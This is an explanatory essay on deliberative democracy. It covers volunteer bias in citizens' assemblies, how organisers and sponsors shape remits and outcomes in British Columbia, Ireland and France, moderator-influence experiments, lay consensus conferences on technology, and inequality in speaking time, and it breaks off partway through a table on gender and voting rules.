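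Another reasonable aim, besides equal chances, is to stay as close to a plain lottery among the volunteers as the quotas permit, as *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes. Raising the lowest chances can also reward lying. In the example, a younger graduate who claimed to have no degree would raise her chance from 10% to about 27%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) addresses this problem.

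The fairness discussed so far is only among volunteers, who were about 3% of the people invited to Climate Assembly UK. The method in Flanigan and colleagues' 2020 paper is meant to give everyone in the population nearly the same chance of a seat. It uses volunteers' recorded characteristics to estimate how likely each was to come forward, then sets their chances of selection in inverse proportion, so someone from a group that volunteers half as often is twice as likely to be selected. In simulations based on Climate Assembly UK, this worked for demographic characteristics but failed when the researchers added climate concern, because the pools contained too few people unconcerned about climate change. The researchers concluded that the organisers would have had to send many more invitations.

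### Interest in the issue

This correction also assumes that the recorded characteristics capture what makes people volunteer. Interest in the subject is an obvious reason to volunteer, and demographic quotas do little to correct for it.

Suppose half the public is interested in an issue, and interested people accept invitations to take part twice as often as the rest. If 4% of people accept overall, then about 5.3% of interested people and 2.7% of the rest do. Of 10,000 people invited, about 267 interested and 133 uninterested people volunteer, so two thirds of the pool is interested.

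If interest is equally common in every demographic group, demographic quotas don't change the share of panel members who are interested. A panel could match the population perfectly on age, sex and education and still be two-thirds interested. Quotas help a little if interest varies between groups. Suppose half the public are graduates, 70% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates are interested, and interested people in each group are twice as likely to volunteer. A quota that holds graduates to half the panel then lowers the interested share only from 67% to 64%.

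The effect on opinion depends on how far interested people disagree with everyone else. If interested people favour a policy by 60 to 40 and uninterested people oppose it by the same margin, the public is evenly split and the panel starts at about 53 to 47. This three-point gap is smaller than the error chance alone could produce in a panel of 100, but chance errors tend to cancel out over many panels and this bias would not.

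*Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (Jacquet, 2017) reviews earlier research and reports that participants tend to be more interested in politics than the public and more confident that they can influence it. One forum in Louisiana also attracted more ideological moderates. These findings mostly concern general political attitudes. Climate Assembly UK's shortage of volunteers who were unconcerned about climate change is more direct evidence that people's views on an issue affect whether they volunteer. However, it is only one case, and concern about climate change is closely linked to opinions on the subject.

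Organisers can ask volunteers about an attitude and set a quota for it, as Climate Assembly UK did. To do this, they need to know how common the attitude is in the population and have enough volunteers who hold it. They also have to choose the right attitude to ask about. An assembly with a quota for climate concern may still be unrepresentative in its members' trust in government, which could affect their recommendations just as much.

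### Why people refuse

The acceptance rates that Jacquet collects range from 1% for some large American events to 30% for the Australian Citizens' Parliament, with deliberative polls at around 20%. Researchers calculate these rates in such different ways that they are hard to compare, but even in the best cases about 70% of the people invited decline.

To find out why people decline to take part, Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had turned down one of three Belgian forums, each with an acceptance rate of about 3%. The G1000 was a one-day national event in 2011, the G100 a weekend in a single municipality, and the Climate Citizens Parliament three weekends organised by a province. None of them paid participants. Recruitment for the G100 ended up far from random. Its volunteers phoned 115 randomly selected numbers, but only three of the people they called attended, and the other 44 participants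 came through friends, family and advertisements.

Three reasons for not taking part came up most often in the interviews. Some people wanted to keep their free time for family or work, some already had plans for that day, and others doubted that the forum would have any effect. The doubters wanted some sign that the forum's message would reach people outside it, though they did not insist on a binding decision. Less often, people felt they did not know enough, disliked speaking in groups, or saw the forum as manipulation by politicians. A retired man said that an audience had once mocked him at a local meeting and he did not want to go through it again. Several people gave more than one reason.

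These refusals differ by the standard of ideal deliberation. A mother of three who prefers to spend the weekend with her family had the chance to take part and turned it down. The retired man's refusal is closer to internal coercion, because he stays away out of fear. Pay, childcare and a reassuring invitation might bring in some people who face obstacles, and nobody should force the others to come. But if the aim is to estimate what everyone would agree to, free refusals distort the result as much as unfree ones if the people who refuse hold different views from those who take part.

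The interviews probably miss the most withdrawn people. Jacquet could question only refusers who agreed to talk to a researcher for 45 minutes to two hours, and 18 of the 34 interviewees had been to university or its equivalent.

### People who avoid ordinary politics

One explanation for low acceptance is that most people dislike politics and would rather leave it to others. *Who Wants to Deliberate* (Neblo, Esterling and colleagues, 2010) tested this with two large representative samples of Americans. The researchers asked people whether they would be willing to deliberate, and recorded how people responded to a real invitation to do so with their own member of Congress. Willingness was more widespread than the researchers expected, and greatest among people less likely to take part in traditional party politics. These people saw deliberation as a partial alternative to "politics as usual".

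This is hard to reconcile with the finding that forums attract the politically interested, unless the kind of invitation matters. A discussion with one's own representative gives people direct access to someone with power, which the doubters Jacquet describes thought the Belgian forums lacked. It also presumably takes less time than three weekends away from home. People who are fed up with parties may want to deliberate and still decline most of the forums that invite them.

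There is some evidence that politically disengaged people benefit when they do take part. *Fostering Reasoning in the Politically Disengaged* (Veri, 2024) studied three panels on local climate policy in the Swiss canton of Zurich, with 62 members in total. Organisers selected members partly by political ideology and how often they voted, and paid each of them 600 francs for four days. Veri used the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) to measure how consistently members reasoned before and after the panels.

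| Members | Average DRI before | Average DRI after |
|---|---|---|
| Those who voted often or always | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Those who voted less often or never | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The infrequent voters started well behind the other members and finished level with them or slightly ahead. If this is right, a forum that leaves such people out loses their views without improving its reasoning. But only 45 members gave usable answers, and part of the initial gap may have been due to chance, in which case that part would have shrunk anyway. Infrequent voters who agree to spend four days discussing climate policy may also learn faster than those who refuse.

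### People no sample reaches

Better recruitment can bring in more of the people on the recruitment list, but some affected people are not on it. Climate Assembly UK admitted foreign citizens who lived in the UK permanently, but not people living abroad, whom British emissions also affect. It excluded children under 16, who will live with the results longer than any of its members. People not yet born cannot take part in any forum, and a forum's recommendations may affect who is born.

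The natural way to include foreigners is to draw the sample from a wider area, as the European Union did with the European Citizens' Panels of 2021–2022, which brought together people from different member states. However, Ballangé observes in *Addressing Self-Exclusion in Upscaled Mini-Publics* (2025) that inequalities of education, gender and social background often grow when forums are scaled up in this way, especially if the subject is complex or unfamiliar. A wider sample can therefore include more nationalities and still leave out more of the disadvantaged people within each. It also still excludes people outside the wider area, such as Bangladeshis in the case of a European panel on climate policy.

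Organisers could include some children by lowering the age limit, though not infants. For everyone else who cannot attend, they could appoint advocates, much as Habermas lets participants argue on behalf of absent people. Advocates can improve members' information by raising objections they would otherwise overlook. But an advocate who accepts a norm is only guessing that the absent people would accept it too. Advocates for children or foreigners can ask some of them, whereas two advocates for future people might disagree about whether their clients would prefer a cooler climate or a richer economy and have no way to ask them.

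It is also hard to decide how many votes to give advocates for future people. If they had votes in proportion to the likely number of future people, they could outvote everyone alive, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on who chose the advocates. If they had only one or two votes, the outcome would still mainly reflect the preferences of people alive now. Letting advocates speak but not vote avoids this problem, but then future people depend on the advocates persuading the members who do vote.

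## Who sets the question, the evidence and the rules in citizens' assemblies

Participants in ideal deliberation can set their own agenda and challenge how the discussion is run, but in a citizens' assembly both are usually settled before the members arrive. A government or parliament has written the question, and a secretariat has chosen the experts, hired moderators for the small groups and divided the weekends into sessions. Staff also usually draft the ballot paper and much of the final report.

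Someone has to set the question, the evidence and the rules for a citizens' assembly, and whoever does so can affect the result. Lang (2008), in *Agenda-setting in deliberative forums*, distinguishes three ways that control of the agenda shapes a decision. It can keep a problem out of the discussion. It can rule out some of the solutions, as when a city asks residents how to close a budget gap but only lets them choose spending cuts. Or the procedure for combining people's views can produce a result that misrepresents those views.

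*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,000 citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and related forums have been held worldwide. Four of the best known show how much organisers decide and what sponsors do with the results.

| Assembly | Members | Length | Remit | Outcome | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | 160 and a chair | 11 months | Keep or replace the province's electoral system | 146 to 7 for recommending a new system | 57% support in a 2005 referendum that required 60%; 39% in 2009 |
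| Ireland, abortion, 2016–2017 | 99 and a chair | Five weekends | The clause in the constitution that restricted abortion | 87% against keeping the clause in full | 66% voted to replace it in 2018 |
| Ireland, gender equality, 2020–2021 | 99 and a chair | About 15 months, largely online | Gender equality, including the constitution's wording on women and the family | 45 recommendations | Voters rejected two related amendments in 2024 |
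| France, climate, 2019–2020 | 150 | Seven sessions over nine months | How to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, with social justice | 149 proposals | The president refused three and the government weakened many others |

### British Columbia: the seat limit and the order of work

British Columbia's assembly considered two serious alternatives to the existing system, in which each district elects one representative, the candidate with the most votes. Under the *single transferable vote* (STV), larger districts elect several representatives each, and voters rank the candidates. Under a *mixed member proportional* system (MMP), districts still elect one representative each, but extra members from party lists bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of votes.

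Lang (2007), who attended all but one of the assembly's weekends, reports in *But Is It for Real?* that staff told members they could not recommend adding to the legislature's 79 seats, although the written mandate did not address this. The limit made MMP less attractive because the version members sketched, with 60% of seats local, would have left about 47 districts, on average two thirds larger than the existing ones. Two of the existing districts already covered more than 160,000 square kilometres each. Several members told Lang afterwards that the limit had probably biased the choice towards STV.

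Ontario's assembly of 2006–2007, which followed British Columbia's model, recommended a mixed-member proportional (MMP) system that would have enlarged the legislature from 107 seats to 129. That is what one would expect if the seat limit influenced the British Columbia assembly's recommendation, although the two provinces differ in other ways.

The staff also influenced the criteria. Another observer, Ratner, reports in *The BC Citizens' Assembly* that the research director, Ken Carty, gave members a list of eight desirable features and asked for their top three. Almost all of them picked the first three on the list, which were local representation, proportionality and voter choice. The order may have steered them, but Carty may have put these features first because the assembly's preliminary report had named them six months earlier. Members also resisted some of what they had been taught.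 The lectures had presented stable government as the existing system's greatest virtue, but every small group ranked strong majority government as the least important value.

In *Democracy and STV*, Rixen draws on Lang's research to report that several groups wanted to discuss social and cultural representation further, including the representation of women. Because members were limited to three criteria and this one had come just below the top three, the staff insisted on moving on.

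The timetable favoured STV too. The staff suggested designing it first because it needed about five decisions and MMP needed fifteen or sixteen. Members finished STV within a weekend but left MMP incomplete. When a member asked why they would not finish MMP before choosing, the chair replied that they could finish it if it won. MMP lost by 123 votes to 31. The chair later said that the process would have been flawless if members had worked out MMP as fully as STV.

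Even so, 47 of the 123 members who chose STV would have had to switch for MMP to win. Snider (2008), reviewing *Designing Deliberative Democracy*, dates the main shift from MMP to STV to the summer, when members were debating on a private website and had not yet begun to design either system. The order of work probably increased STV's margin without deciding the result. The seat limit is harder to dismiss, because members were already complaining in June that it put MMP at a disadvantage.

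On the morning of that vote, a member of the small group Ratner was observing urged the others to "go out of here as a united voice", or the press would "kill us", which Ratner thought was the general feeling. The next day members voted by secret ballot, 142 to 11, against keeping the existing system, and then 146 to 7 to recommend STV. Most supporters of MMP may have voted for the recommendation simply because they preferred STV to the existing system. But if the same people voted both times, at least four of the 11 who wanted no change then voted to recommend one. They may have wanted to show unity, or they may have agreed with a member who argued that the public should have the final say. Either way, the 95% vote for the recommendation overstates how many members thought STV the best system, since only 80% had chosen it over MMP.

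The political scientist Patrick Fournier and his colleagues studied the Canadian and Dutch assemblies in a book discussed in *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies* (French 2012). They found no perceptible bias in how staff presented the options, but thought it "hard to believe" that the experts had no influence at all. Carty co-wrote the book, so its finding of no perceptible bias is not independent.

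The government had set a high threshold for the referendum and spent little on explaining the proposal. In polls before the 2005 vote, two thirds of respondents knew little or nothing about the proposal. STV won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but fell short of the 60% required overall, and support collapsed in the second referendum. The province's politicians have since lost their enthusiasm for citizens' assemblies. A newspaper column reproduced in *NDP Transition Research 2026* reports that when a legislative committee suggested considering another assembly on electoral reform, the premier, David Eby, said he had "no interest in that".

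### Ireland: who writes the amendment

The Irish parliament chose the subjects of both Irish assemblies. The abortion assembly was the first part of a longer one that also considered four other subjects, including climate change. Its members heard from doctors, lawyers and ethicists, and from 17 advocacy groups on different sides. Expert evidence took up much of the longer assembly's time. *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy* analyses more than 380,000 words spoken in its expert testimony, question sessions and other business.

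A majority of members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly wanted to replace the abortion clause with an explicit power for parliament to legislate, and 64% thought the law should allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. In 2018, voters approved an amendment that gave parliament that power. The result, often cited as proof that assemblies work, does show that members had not drifted far from the public. But Irish opinion had been moving towards reform for years, and the public did not vote on whether abortion should be available without restriction as to reasons.

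The gender equality assembly wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and in the wider community. The government proposed an amendment under which the state would only "strive" to support care within families. The assembly also wanted constitutional protection for families not based on marriage. The government proposed to protect those founded on "other durable relationships", and campaigners disputed what that phrase would mean in law. In March 2024, 74% of voters rejected the care amendment and 68% rejected the family amendment.

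Some of those voters presumably opposed what the assembly wanted, while others thought the government's wording was too weak or too vague. The figures do not separate the two groups, so the defeat is poor evidence that the assembly misjudged the public. The episode does show that a sponsor can change a recommendation after the assembly has ended and still present it as the assembly's own.

### France: a fixed target and a selective sponsor

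The French government convened its climate convention after the yellow vest protests, which had begun over a rise in fuel tax. The remit covered how to reach a target, but not whether the target was right. A governance committee appointed by the government divided the work into five themes: housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. Electricity generation had no theme of its own, although the choice between nuclear and renewable power is among the most contested questions in French climate policy.

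As well as giving evidence, experts advised members through a support group while they wrote their measures, and a committee of lawyers turned the measures into legal language. Without this help, the members could hardly have produced proposals that a government could enact. But the help makes it hard to tell how far the proposals were the members' own, since an adviser who calls a measure unworkable may lead members to drop it before anyone votes. For the final votes, members grouped many of the measures together, and they rejected only one notable proposal, a 28-hour working week. This high approval rate is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a member who disliked one measure in a group could reject it only by rejecting the whole group.

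President Emmanuel Macron had promised that the proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. When he received them, he rejected three: a 4% tax on large dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers weakened or postponed many others before parliament passed a climate law in 2021. Members met again in February of that year to assess the government's response and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

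A government that adopts only some of an assembly's recommendations can claim the assembly's authority for the measures it already favoured and quietly drop the others. This selection does not change what members concluded, and Niemeyer and colleagues found that planned impact on policy had no clear effect by itself on how consistently members reasoned.

### Moderators with opinions

Case studies cannot show what members would have decided under different organisers. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) tested one kind of influence directly. They let 107 students on a Yale politics course choose its writing and exam requirements. The students discussed each choice for 15 minutes in groups of about five and then voted by secret ballot. The result bound the whole class, and nobody knew it was an experiment.

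Each moderator read out three scripted statements per discussion. The script, assigned at random, either was neutral or argued for one of the options. Moderators with an opinion could also nod or shake their heads, but could do nothing else to persuade the students. Some complained that the script paralysed them.

In groups with a neutral moderator, 17% of students voted for the less popular writing requirement, which was one short paper and one long one. When the moderator argued for it, its support rose by about 20 percentage points. In the vote on the exam format, 6% of students in neutral groups wanted a single cumulative final, and a moderator who argued for it reduced support for the alternative by about 20 points. Arguing for the more popular option had smaller and less certain effects, partly because few students were left to persuade. A shift of 20 points would not have changed the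 winner in either vote, but it would reverse a 55 to 45 split.

Students may be easier to sway than older people, and most assemblies tell moderators to keep their views to themselves. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the moderator's endorsement from that of the argument that came with it. But Spada and Vreeland cite similar evidence from a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in groups' conclusions. They also cite a study that compared active and passive moderators, none of whom expressed a view, and found no robust difference in participants' opinions. Together these results suggest that moderators influence participants more by revealing their opinions than by intervening actively.

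Formally neutral rules can also affect the outcome. Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned some groups of students a rule that limited turns to one minute and let nobody speak again until everyone had had a chance to speak. In the first discussion, the rule raised support for the less popular option by about 17 points, whatever the moderator did. It had no clear effect in the second, where very few students held the minority view.

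Researchers know less about the effect of changing only the briefing or the experts. Spada and Vreeland suggest that others could use their method to test briefing packs. They also describe a laboratory experiment by Park (2012), in which moderators with more expertise had more influence. If the same is true of expert witnesses, the choice of witnesses matters most on technical subjects, where members find it hardest to check what they hear.

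### Whether safeguards prevent steering

A sponsor can steer a citizens' assembly toward the result it wants without bullying anyone or lying. It can ask members how to do something it has already decided to do, invite experts who disagree only about the details, and have staff sort members' ideas into a few headings before the vote. In *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, Schritt (2025) argues that these procedures, along with moderation and shortage of time, largely produce the tidy consensus of such forums. Sponsors may have even more control over the agenda in one-party states such as China.

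The French remit shows how framing can matter even if everyone acts in good faith. Members who thought the 40% target too strict or too lax could not vote to reject it. Their proposals might be what ideal deliberation would recommend for reaching that target, even if ideal deliberation would have chosen a different target. A narrow remit gives members time to master the subject and gives a government an answer it knows how to use. But that answer is conditional on the remit, and people who cite it later tend not to mention this.

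Organisers can limit their own influence in several ways, and those in British Columbia used most of them. An all-party committee of the legislature approved the senior staff, and academics from two local universities advised on the curriculum. Staff refused to say which electoral system they preferred, even when assembly members asked. When members requested information on the province's population and on falling turnout, staff brought in two experts. A committee of members helped choose nine outside speakers, including advocates for each of the main systems.

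Members told Lang that one of these safeguards, the nine speakers, had little effect, because members had heard most of the arguments before and many had already made up their minds. Having a year to work seems to have helped more. Some members read academic research that the staff had not assigned and shared what they found, which gave the group a check on the lectures. By the end, members were confident enough to force votes on the wording of the final report, which visibly annoyed the chair. They restored the word "proportionality" to a heading from which it had disappeared.

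The broadest evidence comes from *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens’ Assemblies?*, Newig's review of 92 empirical studies. It finds substantial evidence that experts influence what members recommend, including through framing, deference to authority and control of the agenda. These effects are strongest when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or the choice of experts is secretive or one-sided. In assemblies with more time, competing experts and neutral moderators, members were consistently able to reinterpret what experts told them and reach their own judgments. Roberts argues in *Citizen assemblies must report on expert diversity and inclusion* that organisers should be open about how they select experts, which would help outsiders spot a one-sided panel.

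These findings support the usual safeguards but don't prove that each one works, because organisers who allow more time and invite opposing experts may also be less interested in controlling the result. Most of the safeguards protect members' judgment about the evidence and the options but let the sponsor set the question.

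## Lay panels on technical questions

Newig's review found that experts influence citizens' assemblies most when the subject is highly technical. Consensus conferences deal with such subjects, including gene therapy and genetically modified food. They are a form of *participatory technology assessment*, in which the public as well as specialists judge what a technology might do to society and how governments should handle it. Panel members learn about the subject mostly from experts, and must also decide how far to trust them.

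### The Danish format

The name comes from American medicine, where expert panels began holding "consensus development conferences" in 1977 to assess medical technologies. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks 2005) describes how the Danish Board of Technology, a public body with close links to parliament, took up the idea in the late 1980s and gave the experts' role to lay people. The panel works for eight days, spread over about three months.

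| Stage | What the panel does | What others do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first meeting | Reads introductory material | A writer, often a science journalist, drafts the material and a planning committee approves it |
| Two preparatory weekends | Studies the subject, writes the questions for the conference and chooses the speakers | The committee draws up the list of possible speakers |
| Conference, days 1 and 2 | Questions the speakers in public and withdraws to prepare further questions | Speakers answer before an audience |
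| Conference, days 3 and 4 | Writes a report and presents it in public | At some conferences the speakers may reply, after which the panel can revise the report |

Panel members control more of the agenda than members of most citizens' assemblies do, because they write the questions and choose the speakers. But they can choose speakers only from the committee's list, and someone else picks the topic.

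The members also write the report themselves, often working into the early hours of the morning, according to the encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences*. *The Danish Consensus Conference* explains that members in the Danish model are supposed to reach a consensus rather than take a majority vote or bargain. Health Canada's guide to public involvement, however, does not require complete unanimity.

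Participedia, an online database of public participation, counts more than 20 Danish consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011. The Board dates from 1986. EPTA's *Denmark*, a page by the network of European parliamentary technology assessment bodies, records that the act establishing the Board as an independent body ended in 2012. The Board continued as a private foundation and took the name Democracy X in 2024.

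### What panels learn

Cobb, Hamlett and their colleagues collected some of the best data on learning in March 2008. They asked panels at six American universities how the country should manage nanotechnology and related technologies that might enhance human abilities, for example through brain implants. The panels had 74 participants in total (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston 2008, *National Citizens’ Technology Forum*), who each received a 61-page briefing and $500. The panels met in person for a weekend at the start of the month and another at the end. In between, all six joined nine two-hour online sessions, some with experts.

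The organisers tested participants' knowledge before and after with six multiple-choice questions. Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, reports that the average number of correct answers rose from 3.97 to 5.27. He also scored the answers by confidence. A correct answer earned one point if the participant was confident and two if very confident, a correct guess earned nothing, and a confident wrong answer lost a point. On this scale, which runs from −6 to 12, the average rose from 3.72 to 8.96. Much of that gain probably came from greater confidence in answers participants already had right.

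Even after a month of work, the average participant got about one question in eight wrong. Researchers seldom check the panels' reports for factual mistakes, so these tests are among the few direct measures of error. But the tests are narrow, because several questions asked for definitions, such as what a "transhumanist" is, which hardly help anyone decide who should pay for a brain implant.

This may explain why knowledge scores, however Cobb calculated them, did not predict participants' opinions or how those opinions changed. Alternatively, people may have formed their opinions for reasons other than the facts they had learned. If so, an organiser could correct every factual mistake without changing the recommendations much.

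The briefing also included speculative scenes from the future, such as one about a chip that feeds information into the brain during sleep. Scientists had checked that the scenes were technically plausible, but nobody could know whether they would come true. After deliberating, participants tended to oppose the more exotic applications in the questionnaire. Support for implants that would link one person's brain to another's fell from 31% to 11%, while support for implants that detect disease early stayed at 89%. Cobb notes that the wider public similarly distinguishes health benefits from other enhancements.

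### How far parallel panels agreed

If panels that follow the same procedure reach different conclusions, the result depends on who took part or how the discussion happened to go. A single panel's verdict would then be a poor estimate of what ideal deliberation would produce. The six American panels wrote separate reports, which Hamlett and colleagues compared theme by theme.

| Panels that raised the theme | Themes |
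|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | Effective regulation; public information and education |
| 5 of 6 | Fair access; treating disease before enhancing healthy people; safety monitoring; development that maximises benefits |
| 4 of 6 | A formal role for ethics; privacy; health insurance |
| 3 of 6 | Military or terrorist use; environmental damage; the right to refuse enhancement |

On average, a panel raised about nine of the twelve themes. That figure is high partly because the list includes only themes that at least half the panels raised. The panels wrote their reports separately, so the reports presumably also contained ideas that only one or two panels had. Panels that raised the same theme could also disagree about what to do. All six wanted effective regulation, but some recommended a new agency and others a stronger Food and Drug Administration. On the other hand, a panel that left out privacy may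 still have thought it important.

The panels were not independent either. They had read the same briefing, heard the same experts online and spent 18 hours discussing the subject with one another. If the briefing had overstated a danger, all six might have recommended precautions against it.

Cobb reports each site's average rating of risks and benefits from the private questionnaires, on a scale from 1 (more risk) to 3 (more benefit). The averages ranged from 1.8 to 2.5 at the start and from 2.1 to 2.3 at the end, so the sites moved closer together. But 55% of participants had no opinion at the start, so the first averages are based on few people. On a similar scale for worry, the gap between the most and least worried sites did not change.

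Panels in different countries are a more demanding test, since organisers in each country normally choose their own briefing and speakers. *Publics at the technology table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compared consensus conferences on food biotechnology held in Denmark, Canada and Australia in March 1999, and concluded that the model "travels well" across national and cultural settings. The Australian panel's fourteen members, for example, included a stockbroker, a furniture maker and a tarot reader, and they managed to write a joint report on a subject with incomplete science and partisan claims.

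Different verdicts in different countries would not necessarily mean the procedure is unreliable, because countries with different farms, laws and eating habits may have good reason to adopt different policies. The strictest test of reliability would compare independently briefed panels in one country, and neither study did that.

### Judging experts without checking their claims

Lay people cannot rerun a scientist's model over a weekend, but they can ask who pays her, whether her earlier predictions came true, and whether her answers remain consistent when another expert challenges them. They can also recommend that someone better qualified check her work. Participedia describes a Danish panel on genetically modified food that wanted more public research funding so that regulators would know as much as manufacturers.

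In *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) studied a May 2003 Danish conference on the expertise of environmental economists. These economists put prices on harms such as pollution and the loss of species so that governments can weigh them against the cost of prevention. Nineteen experts appeared, nine of them economists.

The most revealing dispute was about the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits for each year of delay. At 5% a year, damage worth a million kroner in 50 years counts as about 87,000 kroner today. At 1% it counts as about 608,000, and at zero as the full million. Supporters of environmental economics had assured the panel that practitioners basically agreed on principles and methods. An environmental sociologist then proposed a rate of zero, and the economists who answered her disagreed among themselves about the right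 rate.

The panel members could see that the experts disagreed about the rate, and that someone could choose a rate to get a convenient answer, without knowing the correct rate themselves. They called the economists' method a useful practical tool, but only if analysts stated their uncertainties publicly and other disciplines took part in designing and reviewing the studies. This was a sensible response to a dispute they could not settle.

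The same conference shows where such indirect judgments can go wrong. The panel's report repeated parts of the sociologist's testimony almost word for word. Blok attributes her success partly to her command of the technical material and partly to her skill in staging the disagreement, so an equally skilful speaker with a worse argument might have influenced the panel just as much.

Suspicion of one person's motives can also spread to others. The Danish government had recently cut environmental spending and put the statistician Bjørn Lomborg, a controversial critic of environmentalists, in charge of a new institute that relied on environmental economics. Lomborg did not attend, but Blok thinks the association probably made panel members more suspicious of the economists who did. An expert's political connections are a reason to check her claims more carefully, but they do not make those claims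 false.

Questioning also works only if somebody in the room knows what to challenge. Denmark had several self-declared ecological economists, who might have questioned the idea of nature as a form of capital, but none were among the speakers in 2003. If all the speakers rely on the same faulty estimate, their answers will agree and the panel will have no reason to doubt them.

Blok could not observe the panel's private discussions, so he had to infer whom the members trusted from their report, the public sessions and an interview with the organiser. The American figures at least suggest that lay people do not simply defer to scientists. Over a month, the share of participants who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82% to 66%, while the share who thought most scientists were confident of this rose from 92% to 96%.

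### Value questions treated as technical ones

The sociologist Brian Wynne objects that organisers of public engagement often start from the scientists' view of an issue and treat the public as lacking knowledge. He argues that they turn disagreements about values into technical questions and leave little room for dissent. The 2003 briefing material, for example, attributed the difficulty of pricing biodiversity to a lack of systematic research. Better research might satisfy someone who thinks economists have got the price wrong, but not someone who objects to pricing a species at all.

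The Board had also asked about the strengths and weaknesses of environmental economics, to avoid a polarised argument. The panel could still have rejected the method outright, but the framing made conditional approval more likely. Framing may have had a similar effect in the United States. By the end of the forum, the share of participants who thought people should avoid technologies that interfere with natural human development had risen from 39% to 53%. Yet none of the twelve common themes in the reports was a call to avoid such technologies, and five of the six panels wanted to maximise their benefits. When a panel has to recommend how to manage a technology, members who want to avoid it altogether may find it hard to include their view in the report.

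One reply is that lay panels raise questions of value even when nobody asks them to. The Danish panel wrote that ethical considerations "should not be left to economists", and most of the American panels asked for fair access and a formal role for ethics. Blok accepts that the danger Wynne describes is real but thinks organisers can reduce it by keeping the initial question open and inviting experts who understand both the technical details and the ethics. He judged that in 2003 the speakers from the Ethical Council and a conservation group were too vague to challenge the economists, while the sociologist and a natural scientist could challenge the economists' own arguments.

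Organisers of recent forums on genome editing have started closer to Wynne's position. CSPO (2022), a research centre at Arizona State University, describes four American forums on editing human genes, held in Boston, Phoenix, Waco and online. Their organisers assumed that the technology raises social questions that experts cannot answer alone. *Public Engagement in Agricultural Biotechnology* (2025) describes workshops on gene editing in farming and food in the United States, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and compares the narratives that emerged in each. Comparing narratives suits Wynne's concern better than counting shared recommendations, since people who support the same rule may see the problem quite differently.

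### Scale and influence

Sceptics also doubt that such small panels can represent a country. In a random panel of 15, a view that 10% of the public hold has about a one in five chance of having no supporter. Relying on volunteers makes this worse. Only 9% of the American participants, or roughly one person per panel, were Republicans, compared with 27% of the public.

More panels would help. Hendriks describes the German *planning cell*, a group of about 25 people who work through a fixed four-day programme while other cells do the same. In 2001–2002 the Bavarian government commissioned 18 cells on consumer protection, with 425 members in all. The drawback is that each cell hears only its own discussions, so the organisers have to combine the results and draft the report, although representatives of the cells approve it. Advocates of small panels can also reply that they want to discover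 which considerations matter to informed lay people, not to measure how many people hold each view. That is a good reason to use a panel to find arguments, but a much weaker reason to treat its verdict as an estimate of what everyone would agree to.

The panels' influence on policy has varied. Danish organisers could usually expect some attention from parliament, but in 2003 the parliamentary group on environmental policy did not discuss the panel's report, which the Board's project coordinator called disappointing and unusual. In the United States, *The U.S. National Citizens’ Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* points out that recruiters told people the aim was to produce recommendations for policy makers, although the forum had no formal link to their decisions. Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, found that most participants regarded the forum as a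 research project and expected little wider effect.

Cobb found that participants left feeling more competent to take part in politics but slightly less confident that officials would listen. He recommends giving future panels a definite link to policy. He also asks whether a cheaper form of engagement could inform people just as well, a comparison few researchers had made.

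## Who speaks and who is listened to

A few members of a panel may do most of the talking even if the panel matches the population and hears balanced evidence. Critics of deliberation argue that informal hurdles can keep people from taking part equally even when they have the formal right to speak. *Equal Partners in Dialogue* (Gerber, 2014) therefore checks both whether participants were admitted and how much they contributed.

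Researchers look for inequality in each member's share of speaking time, in interruptions, in uptake and in influence. Interruptions show how others treat a member while she is speaking. Uptake is whether anyone responds to her point, for instance by answering her question or building on her proposal. Influence is whether she changes the result. A member can do well on one of these measures and badly on another; for example, someone who talks for a quarter of the meeting may persuade nobody.

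### A number for unequal speaking

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure inequality in speaking time. Suppose five people speak for 1, 3, 5, 9 and 12 minutes, or 30 minutes in total. The differences between every possible pair of speakers add up to 56 minutes. Dividing 56 by the number of people times the total speaking time (5 × 30 = 150) gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.37. It would be 0 if everyone spoke for the same amount of time, and 0.8, the maximum for five people, if one person did all the talking. The maximum gets closer to 1 in larger groups.

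*Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015) reports that, among people who posted in an optional online forum, the inequality coefficient for the amount they contributed was 0.467 online and 0.345 in face-to-face discussion. Online participation was far more unequal still when the calculation included people who never posted.

The coefficient does not show who the quiet people are. It would be 0.37 whether the person who spoke for one minute was a professor or a cleaner. To find out whether social status affects speaking time, researchers have to compare the average speaking times of people of different status.

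### An experiment on gender and voting rules

In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker put 470 people into 94 groups of five at two sites in the United States. They randomly varied the number of women in each group, from none to five, and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously.

Members knew that they would later do a task for money, but not that it would be correcting spelling mistakes. Their group first had to choose the "most just" principle for redistributing what its members earned, and to think of the principle as applying to society too. The options included letting everyone keep their own earnings, guaranteeing a minimum income and sharing everything equally. The groups talked for 25 minutes on average, without an active moderator, and voted by secret ballot. Each member then privately named the most influential person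 in the group.

The researchers recorded every member on a separate audio track. The table shows the average share of the talking per person, where an equal share would be 20%.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
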